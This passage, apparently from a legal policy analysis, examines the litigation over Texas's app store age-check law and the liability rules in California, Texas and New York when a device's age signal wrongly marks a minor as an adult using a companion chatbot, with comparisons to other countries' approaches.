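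However, a state may keep minors from sexual material that is obscene for them, even if adults have a right to it. Texas requires websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is such material. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld that law by six votes to three. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that minors had no right to the material and that the burden on adults was incidental. It distinguished *Reno* and *Ashcroft* as cases about laws that banned speech and offered age checks only as a defence. Texas therefore did not have to prove that filters would be less effective.

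The decision does not automatically cover age checks for other speech. ICLE cites a footnote in which the majority agreed that a burden on fully protected speech gets the same level of scrutiny as a ban.

### The Texas app store law

SB 2420 requires app stores to check users' ages and obtain parents' consent. In October 2025, CCIA, a trade group whose members include Apple and Google, sued over the law. Students Engaged in Advancing Texas also sued that month, together with two minors.

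On December 23, 2025, Judge Robert Pitman of the US District Court for the Western District of Texas issued a preliminary injunction blocking Texas's SB 2420 while the case continues. He compared it to a law requiring every bookstore to check customers' ages at the door and to get a parent's consent before a child could enter, and again before the child could buy a book.

Pitman applied strict scrutiny for two reasons. First, the law's exemptions favoured some content, since a minor needed a parent's consent to download a newspaper's app but not to download the College Board's. Second, Texas had acknowledged at the hearing that it wanted to shield minors from speech it considered harmful. He found no compelling interest in keeping teenagers from apps such as the Associated Press's, and thought that restricting almost every app to reach the harmful ones was far from the least restrictive approach.

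Texas appealed and asked Pitman to suspend the injunction during the appeal, but he refused in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026). The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, suspended it on May 28, 2026, in two paragraphs without explanation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Lifts Block on Texas Age Requirements for Apps* (2026). Law professor Goldman objected in *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things* (2026) that an unexplained order is virtually impossible to appeal. He opposes all online age-check mandates, but his procedural objection would apply to any law.

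On June 4, the same three Fifth Circuit judges replaced that order with a longer one, *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), which gave the reasons. Judge Haynes agreed only with the result, so two judges support the reasoning.

The two judges reasoned mainly that SB 2420 regulates commercial transactions. They wrote that an app listing proposes a deal even if the app is free, because the user gives personal data in exchange and accepts terms of service, some of which waive the right to sue. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech, and the judges thought the law would probably survive that test. They added that it might not regulate speech at all.

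They also read the exemptions differently from Pitman. In their view, the exemption for emergency apps depends on why people need the service, and the one for entrance tests depends on who runs the app. If either exemption caused a problem, a court could remove it and keep the rest of the law.

The two judges also disagreed with Pitman's finding that parts of the law were too vague. They read a "material" change to an app as one that could influence whether a parent lets a child keep using it. Switching a companion chatbot to a model more likely to engage in romantic role play would surely qualify, at least if the terms or privacy policy changed too.

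Their other two criticisms were procedural. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a challenger seeking to strike down a whole law on First Amendment grounds must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The judges thought it highly unlikely that the challengers had done so. They also thought Pitman should have limited the injunction to the plaintiffs and identified CCIA members. If that view prevails, a future injunction could excuse Apple and Google but not a small rival store outside CCIA.

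The argument about commerce is open to a strong objection. ICLE replies that a bookstore does not lose its protection by selling books, and WLF's *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Paxton* (2026) warns that the "commerce" label threatens much fully protected speech. A newspaper's website also has terms of service and collects readers' data, so the same reasoning might let a state require a parent's consent to read it. The two judges answered that otherwise any company could escape ordinary regulation by including some speech in what it sells. Their concern is fair, but Texas could ban unfair contract terms for minors directly, without requiring a parent's approval for products such as a dictionary.

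ICLE also argues that federal courts have consistently rejected the contract argument in social media cases. That is less true than it was. One ruling ICLE quotes went against Ohio's social media law for minors, but in June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, sided with Ohio, according to *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment* (Masnick, 2026), which is critical of the decision.

On June 10, the students asked the Supreme Court to restore the injunction (docket, *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton*, 2026). CCIA made a similar request. The Court denied both requests on July 6 in two one-sentence orders (Stanciuc, 2026, *Supreme Court won't block Texas app-store age check*).

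None of these orders settles whether SB 2420 is constitutional. Pitman was predicting how the full case would end, and the Fifth Circuit judges were predicting how the appeal of his order would end. The Supreme Court gave no reasons for its order. Texas can enforce the law while the lawsuits continue.

A Fifth Circuit panel heard the appeal itself on August 4. According to *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law* (Swift, 2026), the argument centred on whether an app store is more like a bookstore or a shopping mall with every kind of shop. The judges seemed interested in sending the case back to Pitman to weigh the law's constitutional and unconstitutional applications under *Moody*. They do not appear to have ruled by early December.

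If the case returns to Pitman, he will have to consider how the law affects casino games, dictionaries, dating apps and chatbots. The result may depend on whether he counts apps or downloads. Counting apps would give a dictionary that few teenagers download as much weight as Instagram, while counting downloads could make the outcome depend on a handful of popular apps.

### A duty to filter what minors see

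A separate Texas law, HB 18, requires social media services to make users register their ages before opening accounts. The services must also keep known minors from seeing content that promotes suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, drug abuse, bullying or sexual exploitation.

On July 24, 2026, a Fifth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* that Section 230, which protects services from liability for other people's content, overrides the filtering duty. The majority, in an opinion by Judge Douglas (2026), therefore did not decide the First Amendment question. It treated a challenge to the law's age checks for sexual websites as settled by *Free Speech Coalition*.

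In *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas*, Calvert (2026) welcomed the July ruling but warned that Judge Ho's dissent would undermine Section 230. On October 28, the full Fifth Circuit vacated the July opinion and agreed to rehear the case, *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026). It has not yet announced a date for argument.

Even if the platforms win again, the ruling may not help chatbot companies much. HB 18's filtering duty concerns posts that users write, but a model generates a chatbot's replies. A deployer that cannot use Section 230 as a defense will have to rely more on the First Amendment.

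The vacated opinion also held that students, an advertising agency and a man who posts about bipolar disorder could not challenge the filtering duty. HB 18 regulates platforms, and these plaintiffs had not shown a substantial risk that a platform would censor them because of it. If the full court agrees, some users may have to depend on the regulated company to sue, and a company that supports the law won't do so. Teenagers are in a stronger position to challenge SB 2420, because that law directly stops them from downloading an app without a parent's consent.

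### Store checks and typed birth dates

Lawyers disagree about whether covering every app helps an app store law. Thayer expected breadth to make the law look like a neutral rule about contracts, and the June order supports him so far. Pitman considered the breadth a serious fault.

The exemptions were one of Pitman's two reasons for applying strict scrutiny, so a law without them might be easier to defend in court. But without the emergency exemption, a child would need a parent's approval to download a crisis hotline's app.

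California's operating system signal burdens adults much less than a store check, because they don't have to prove the age they enter. In the most relevant ruling, the district court left HB 18's age registration in force because the challengers had not shown that it prohibited speech by itself. The signal also relies on what a parent enters at home, so it is somewhat like the filters the Court preferred in *Ashcroft*.

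A court would still have to examine how the age signal is used. If another law makes a chatbot refuse everyone under 16, that refusal restricts speech even though the birth date was easy to enter. A developer might also object to being required to request an age its app never uses. New York's device bill would lose most of the legal advantage of an age signal because it does not accept self-declaration.

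### Whether a chatbot's replies are speech

The best-known ruling on this question came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI's maker over her son's death. The company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbot wrote. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. But she declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, as *The Listener’s First Amendment* explains.

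The parties settled before an appeals court could review the point, and no later ruling seems to have decided it. In a motion to dismiss, Character.AI has also argued that the First Amendment bars all private injury claims of this kind because they challenge expressive speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues for protection partly because Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. He also argues that companies make editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails, much as the Supreme Court recognised in *Moody* for social media feeds. The first argument seems stronger, because it doesn't depend on what the company meant. A company may choose to train a chatbot to be encouraging without knowing that it will encourage a particular teenager to stop eating.

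Denying all protection would also be troubling. A commentator told Bloomberg Law that the government could then order chatbots to say there are only two genders. Courts may want to avoid giving officials that power over adults' conversations, even if they would let states protect children.

An adult's messages to a chatbot are probably speech, even if the chatbot's replies are not. A law that requires adults to show ID before they can write to a chatbot about their depression would therefore still raise a First Amendment question.

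### Rules for deployers and model providers

A chatbot law avoids the complaint that it restricts weather apps and dictionaries, but many of its duties raise a different problem because they depend on what the chatbot writes. FIRE, a free-speech group, argues that states are applying to chatbots the kind of rules that courts have blocked for social media. If chatbot replies are protected speech, some duties in these laws look more likely than others to survive a court challenge.

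| Duty towards minors | Closest ruling | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Block sexually explicit replies | *Free Speech Coalition* | Intermediate scrutiny, if the replies are obscene for minors |
| Prevent flattery, romantic talk or claims to be conscious | *Brown* | Strict scrutiny |
| Refuse minors a companion chatbot altogether | *Brown* | Strict scrutiny |
| Turn off push notifications | A 2026 ruling on California's feeds law | Possibly not a restriction on speech |

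Georgia's law is closest to the one upheld in *Free Speech Coalition*, because it ties age estimation to the risk of sexually explicit content. The match is imperfect because a chatbot has no fixed body of content to measure against that law's one-third threshold for sexual material.

New York's list of unsafe features extends well beyond sexual content to flattery and personal opinions. The federal GUARD Act would keep minors from AI companions entirely. If courts follow *Brown*, governments will need good evidence that these features cause harm. Records of a teenager's last conversations with a chatbot are more direct evidence than the studies in *Brown*, but they come from a few terrible cases. A judge may also want to know how often such chatbots harm the minors who use them.

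The last row of the table comes from California's law on addictive feeds. In August, a federal judge refused to block the law, reasoning that a personalised feed for minors is a "mirror" of their interests, not speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). EPIC, which supported the state in court, distinguishes removing hate speech, which expresses a view, from tuning a feed to keep people scrolling regardless of its content. This reasoning applies well to turning off a chatbot's notifications, but less well to the daily time limit in Adam's Law, which also limits how much a teenager can read and write.

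Adam's Law may be easier to defend because deployers can choose between checking ages and giving everyone the minors' protections. But if a small company can't afford the check, its adult users will get the children's version, which was the Court's concern in *Reno*.

The editorial argument would apply most directly to a duty on model providers. A state that made providers train their models to answer 13-year-olds differently would be regulating the training and guardrail choices that Barthold thinks *Moody* protects. A rule that only required providers to accept an age band from the deployer would interfere with those choices much less.

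## Who is liable when the duty is shared or the signal is wrong

A law that only makes companies pass on and accept an age band interferes little with what a chatbot writes, but someone must still be liable when the band is wrong. Suppose a 14-year-old sets up his own phone and enters 1990 as his birth year. He opens a companion app, and the phone sends it the band "18 and over". After a few weeks, the deployer's software, which predicts age from how people write, estimates a 75% chance that he is a minor and that his most likely age is 14.

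### What the deployer has to do

Under California's amended Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), as GovBuddy reproduces it, a developer that receives a signal is "deemed to have actual knowledge of the age range". Because the phone's signal identifies the boy as an adult, the law treats the deployer as knowing that he is one unless it has "clear and convincing" information to the contrary. A 75% prediction probably does not meet that standard.

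The act's examples of such information mostly involve what the adult account holder tells the company. If the boy's mother writes that the profile belongs to her 14-year-old, her statement overrides the phone's age signal, and the law treats the deployer as knowing his real age band. The outcome is less clear if the boy himself types "I'm 14". The list of examples is open-ended, so his message could count, but people who use companion chatbots often write in character.

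The deployer may be able to protect a young user without determining his age. The act governs how a company determines a user's age, and a company that turns off romantic role play for anyone who mentions homework is arguably not doing that.

In Texas the message would come from the app store, which should have done more than accept a typed date. The message could still be wrong if the boy had borrowed his brother's ID. The state's SB 2420 requires the developer to use the store's information and has no rule for conflicting evidence, so under that act alone the deployer can probably leave him on the adult version. The deployer's legal protection depends on having "relied in good faith" on the store. A court might decide that a company is no longer relying in good faith when its own software indicates that the user is 14, but the act sets no threshold for how strong that evidence must be.

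New York's device bill, S. 8102-B, gives more weight to a signal that a user is a minor than to one that the user is an adult. If the device reports a minor, the deployer must treat the signal as "an authoritative indicator" of age, according to the New York State Senate's text. A report of "18 and over" would not have that status, and the deployer would have to determine the user's age under whatever other law applied, such as the state's new chatbot law. The bill also forbids a developer to willfully disregard clear and convincing information that a signal is wrong, but this clause is attached to the rule about minors, so it may not cover a false adult signal.

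| | California AB 1043, as amended | Texas SB 2420 | New York S. 8102-B (not passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the "adult" signal | A birth date or age typed into the phone | The app store's check | The operating system company's check |
| Weight of that signal | Primary indicator of age | The developer must use it | None stated |
| What overrides it | Clear and convincing internal information | Nothing stated | Possibly clear and convincing information |
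| Protection for a deployer if it is wrong | Yes, after a good-faith effort to comply | Yes, after good-faith reliance | No general protection |

New York's asymmetry makes sense for safer defaults because a child whom the phone misidentifies as an adult loses all the protections meant for children, which is worse than an adult losing some features after being misidentified as a minor.

Even if the deployer concludes that the boy is a minor, his phone will keep sending every other app a signal that he is an adult. None of the three texts requires a developer to send a correction to the phone or the store when a signal looks wrong, so the developer of the next companion app he installs will have to work out his age without the first deployer's finding.

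### Who answers for the harm

Suppose the chatbot then encourages the boy to hurt himself. In California, an operating system company that made a good-faith effort to comply "shall not be liable for an erroneous signal", or for what a developer does after receiving it. The act as first passed in 2025 gave this protection only to operating systems and app stores, but the 2026 amendment gave developers a similar one. All three kinds of company can now have a defence for the same mistake, and the act sets no penalty for the person who typed the false date.

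How much this protects the deployer depends on what being liable "for an erroneous signal" means. On a narrow reading, the state cannot fine the deployer for treating the boy as an adult. A broader reading would also block a family's claim that the deployer should have realised he was a child.

Neither reading easily covers a claim about the chatbot's replies themselves. The family's best argument may be the one Matthew Raine makes, that adults shouldn't get such replies either. If the replies would have been dangerous to a suicidal adult, the family does not need to show that anyone knew the boy's age.

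An earlier draft would have protected deployers much more. According to a California Legislature analysis, the draft would have presumed that a developer relying on the signal in good faith complied with any state law requiring online age verification or parental consent, unless credible evidence showed that the signal was wrong. The enacted version has no such presumption and preserves the protections in other laws. A child who suffers actual harm can therefore still try to sue under Adam's Law, although the deployer would presumably reply that it had determined the child's age from the signal, as California required.

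The Texas act's good-faith defences cover only the duties the act itself creates, and its remedies are "in addition to any other action or remedy provided by law". The family could still sue for negligence or a defective product, and the company's own 75% prediction would be evidence against it.

A developer also violates the Texas act if it enforces its terms of service against a minor who accepted them without a parent's consent. The protection for good-faith reliance covers the duty to verify age and consent, which is in a separate section. Many companies' terms send disputes to private arbitration. Read literally, the act could penalise a company for invoking such a clause against the boy in such a lawsuit, even though the store had reported that he was an adult.

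The New York bill's one relevant exception, which California's law shares, rules out liability for harm that arises because someone other than the person the signal describes is using the device. It wouldn't apply to a boy using his own phone, but it would if he had borrowed his mother's. The phone would then have correctly reported its main user as an adult, and no company would have broken the signal law. Only the deployer could have noticed that the boy was using it.

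### A reason not to look

There is a good argument for protecting companies that rely on a signal. If a start-up were fully liable for Apple's or Google's mistakes, it would have to check every user's age again, and the signal would no longer spare users from sending a face scan or a passport.

But the protection can also give companies a reason to avoid learning users' ages, as COPPA's knowledge rule did. In the example, the deployer would have only a report of "18 and over" if it didn't use the prediction software. The software worsens its legal position by adding evidence that the user is a minor. A court might later call that evidence clear and convincing, and then all the duties towards minors would apply.

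California forbids a developer to "willfully disregard" such evidence. That covers a company that predicts users' ages and ignores strong results, but perhaps not one that never makes a prediction. Much depends on whether the information was "otherwise available to the developer". A message such as "I'm in eighth grade" is arguably available even if nobody has read it, because it is on the company's server, but that is harder to argue for an age prediction the company never made.

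Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that 1,000 minors use a chatbot on phones that report them as adults, and that they suffer an average of $100 of harm a year. If software that costs $20,000 would find 600 of them, it would prevent $60,000 of harm a year.

| Liability rule | What the deployer saves in damages by running the software | Is it worth $20,000 to the deployer? |
|---|---|---|
| Liable for all the harm | $60,000 | Yes |
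| Protected whenever it relied on the signal | $0 | No |
| Protected only if it also ran a reasonable check | $100,000 | Yes |

Under the last rule, a deployer that does nothing pays for all $100,000 of harm. One that runs the software prevents $60,000 of it and is not liable for the remaining $40,000, which involves children whom a reasonable check would miss. The rule therefore gives deployers a strong reason to check users' ages.

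This would reduce adults' privacy, because the company would have to analyse their conversations to work out which users are children. A legislature could limit the condition to companies that already analyse conversations, for instance to personalise advertising. A company that uses messages to predict which users will buy a subscription would have trouble explaining why it can't also use them to look for 14-year-olds.

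### When every app knows

A correct signal can cause the opposite problem. Suppose a small recipe chatbot has 10,000 users in California, makes its money from advertising, and has never asked anyone's age. Once the act applies, the company must request the signal, and signals from 300 phones show that their users are under 13. The company now has actual knowledge about all 300, so COPPA's parental-consent duties apply.

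The signal also matters for older children. The act requires developers to use it to comply with "applicable law", and LexBlog notes that a legislative analysis pointed to a section of California's consumer privacy act that restricts the sale and sharing of personal information when a business actually knows the consumer is under 16. IEEE Standards Association's *California’s Online Age Verification Bill* predicts that the signal will affect how companies collect data, serve advertisements and set default privacy settings.

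This is a strength of the law when it applies to a social network that has long avoided learning users' ages. But the recipe company may find it cheaper to refuse 300 children than to contact 300 families. Those children would lose access to a harmless product because the law made the company ask for users' ages when it had no need to know them.

Companies will learn about existing users as well as new ones. If someone downloaded an app before 2027 and the developer has updated it since the start of 2026, the developer must request an age signal by July 1, 2027. Many older phones may still have no age to report by then.

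The signal can also give a service false knowledge that an adult is a child. If a father sets up a phone for his nine-year-old and later uses it himself, the phone may keep reporting "under 13". He can tell the chatbot that he is 41, but the service can't easily distinguish his claim from a child's false one.

Two devices can also send different age signals for one account. Suppose a teenager's phone reports "13 to 15", but he logs in to the same chatbot on a family laptop that reports an adult. Under California's act, the company is treated as knowing the user's age range on any website where he can create an account for the same app, apparently whichever device he uses. The laptop's signal describes its main user, who may be his mother. The act has no rule for which signal takes priority, but keeping the younger age band seems safer when it only changes the chatbot's settings.

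An earlier draft of California's amendment, published by CalMatters (2026), would have limited this effect by giving the company actual knowledge only when the user opened the app from a specified device. That would have avoided the conflict with the laptop, but a teenager could have escaped the protections by switching devices.

### Penalties and private lawsuits

| Law or bill | Maximum civil penalty | Can a family sue under it? |
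|---|---|---|
| California AB 1043 | $2,500 per affected child if negligent, $7,500 if intentional | No |
| California, Adam's Law | $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional | Yes, if a child suffers actual harm from a breach of the main rules on safer design |
| Texas SB 2420 | No amount of its own; the state's consumer law applies | Possibly |
| New York S. 8102-B (not passed) | $10,000 per violation | No |

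These penalties add up across a user base. If a deployer negligently failed to request signals for 1,000 children, California could seek $2.5 million under AB 1043. New York could seek $10 million under its bill if a court counted each child as one violation, though the bill doesn't define how to count violations. For the boy in the example, the California penalty would be $2,500, a negligible amount for a large company. A damages award for a child's death could be far larger.

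The fines therefore discourage companies from skipping a duty altogether, while private lawsuits do more to deter rare but severe harms. Texas is the least certain case. Pillsbury warns that consumers or guardians might sue under the state's deceptive trade practices law, whose remedies can include economic damages, court orders and attorneys' fees.

The bill would let New York's attorney general seek damages, profits made from a violation, money the company obtained through it, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data, in addition to a penalty. It rules out private lawsuits under the article "or under any other law". This wording is clumsy, but it seems intended to stop families from using a breach of the signal rules to support another claim.

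### The Institute's division of duties

Winecoff and Cooper wrote their proposal for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. For laws that require safer defaults, Winecoff and Cooper would divide the work as follows:

- Deployers keep primary legal responsibility, including for whether the age information they use is good enough, wherever it came from.
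- Mobile operating systems, if the law involves them at all, supply an age signal when an app with a legal duty to act on it asks.
- App stores have no legal duty to send age signals.

In the example, the deployer would have to show that a typed birth date was adequate for its product, not just that the age signal came from the phone. A typed date might be adequate for a homework helper that turns off late-night notifications for teenagers, but this would be much harder to show for a companion app with sexual role play.

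The proposal would also spare the recipe company, as long as no law required it to treat minors differently. The phone would not have to send the company an age band, so the company wouldn't acquire knowledge it had no use for. Winecoff and Cooper also want the signal sent only on request, because sending it automatically gives companies more chances to combine it with browsing histories or location data.

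Small deployers would still be liable for a signal they can't inspect. Winecoff and Cooper partly address this by calling for independent evaluators to get access to the systems and data behind age checks. If an evaluator published how often each phone company's signal was wrong, a start-up could decide which users needed a second check. This access would require Apple and Google to open systems they usually keep private.

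The division applies only to safer defaults. A legislature that wanted to keep every minor off companion chatbots could accept Winecoff and Cooper's reasoning and still give app stores a role in blocking access.

### Layers that do different jobs

The Age Verification Providers Association argues that the layers are "not interchangeable". It says the operating system has information about the device or account, the app store about the download, and the service about what the person is trying to reach. The association was responding to a network of adult websites that wanted phone and computer companies to check ages instead of the sites.

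The association also points out that a device setting gives a website no audit trail showing how the phone company checked someone's age and no contractual guarantee that the answer is right. A deployer that hires a verification provider can negotiate for both, and may be able to recover its losses if the provider gets an age wrong.

Winecoff and Cooper raise the main objection to sharing duties between layers, which is that it gives several companies the same job. They add that an app may then receive inconsistent signals during a single interaction. The association praises app store laws for putting duties on both the store and the developer, but in Texas the developer's duty is largely to use the store's answer.

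Suppose the app store's age check misses 10% of minors and a deployer's own check misses 20%. If the errors are independent, 20 out of 1,000 minors will get past both checks. If the deployer only reuses the store's result, 100 will get through, even though two companies have formally verified each user's age. A second check adds protection only if it uses new evidence, such as the conversation or the face of the person using the phone.

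The association and the Institute have different interests, but both want the service to remain responsible. They disagree more about the app store. The association considers it an essential extra layer, while the Institute would leave it out of signalling.

### Shared duties in other countries

Germany gives each layer a different duty. Lueks and colleagues explain that a reform of its youth-protection rules requires operating systems and app stores to integrate parental controls. Content providers must still keep harmful material from children, using strict age verification for the most harmful material and at least lighter measures for material rated 16 and over. If a child in Germany reaches a pornography site that has no age check, the site cannot use the phone's parental controls as a defense.

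The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can use to take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect them, but it does not require platforms to process extra personal data to find out which users are minors. Lueks and colleagues report that, under the European Commission's guidelines, platforms should verify that the data sources behind an age check are trustworthy. A platform would therefore find it hard to excuse a mistake by pointing to a birth date a teenager had typed into a phone.

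The act's definition of an online platform fits chatbots awkwardly, because it essentially describes a service that spreads its users' content to the public. A site where people publish companion characters for others to use fits this definition better than a private conversation with one assistant.

Britain's Online Safety Act, as Parliament passed it in 2023, has a similar gap. Its main duties cover search services, pornography providers and services where users share content with each other. British data protection rules apply more broadly, to online services that children are likely to use. These services must either treat every user as a child or reliably distinguish children from adults. Adam's Law gives companion chatbots much the same choice.

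In 2025, Australia's eSafety Commissioner registered industry codes that put separate duties on app stores, device suppliers and online services. The codes also require companion chatbots to keep sexually explicit and self-harm material from minors.

Brazil's 2025 statute on children's online safety, Law 15.211, combines the layers most fully. Operating systems and app stores must assess users' ages and offer apps an age signal. Online services must be able to receive that signal and must also have their own safeguards. One company's compliance does not excuse the others. In the example of the 14-year-old, a Brazilian deployer could not rely on the phone's signal alone, whereas SB 2420 protects a Texan deployer that relies on the app store.

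### The first enforcement figures

Britain has the clearest early record of enforcement, though it concerns pornography sites. The Age Verification Providers Association cites Ofcom figures showing that 64 of the 100 most popular pornography services had age checks by June 2026, up from 41 the previous August. Another ten had blocked British users. Ofcom had investigated 88 adult services, and 73% of them had introduced checks or blocked British visitors. It had also fined seven providers, which together ran 24 sites.

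A regulator can find a missing age check by visiting the website, but to find a wrong age signal it needs records from the phone company and the deployer, as well as the user's real age. California's attorney general will be able to seek penalties over such signals starting January 1, 2027. No court appears to have decided yet who must pay when a phone's signal wrongly identifies a child as an adult.
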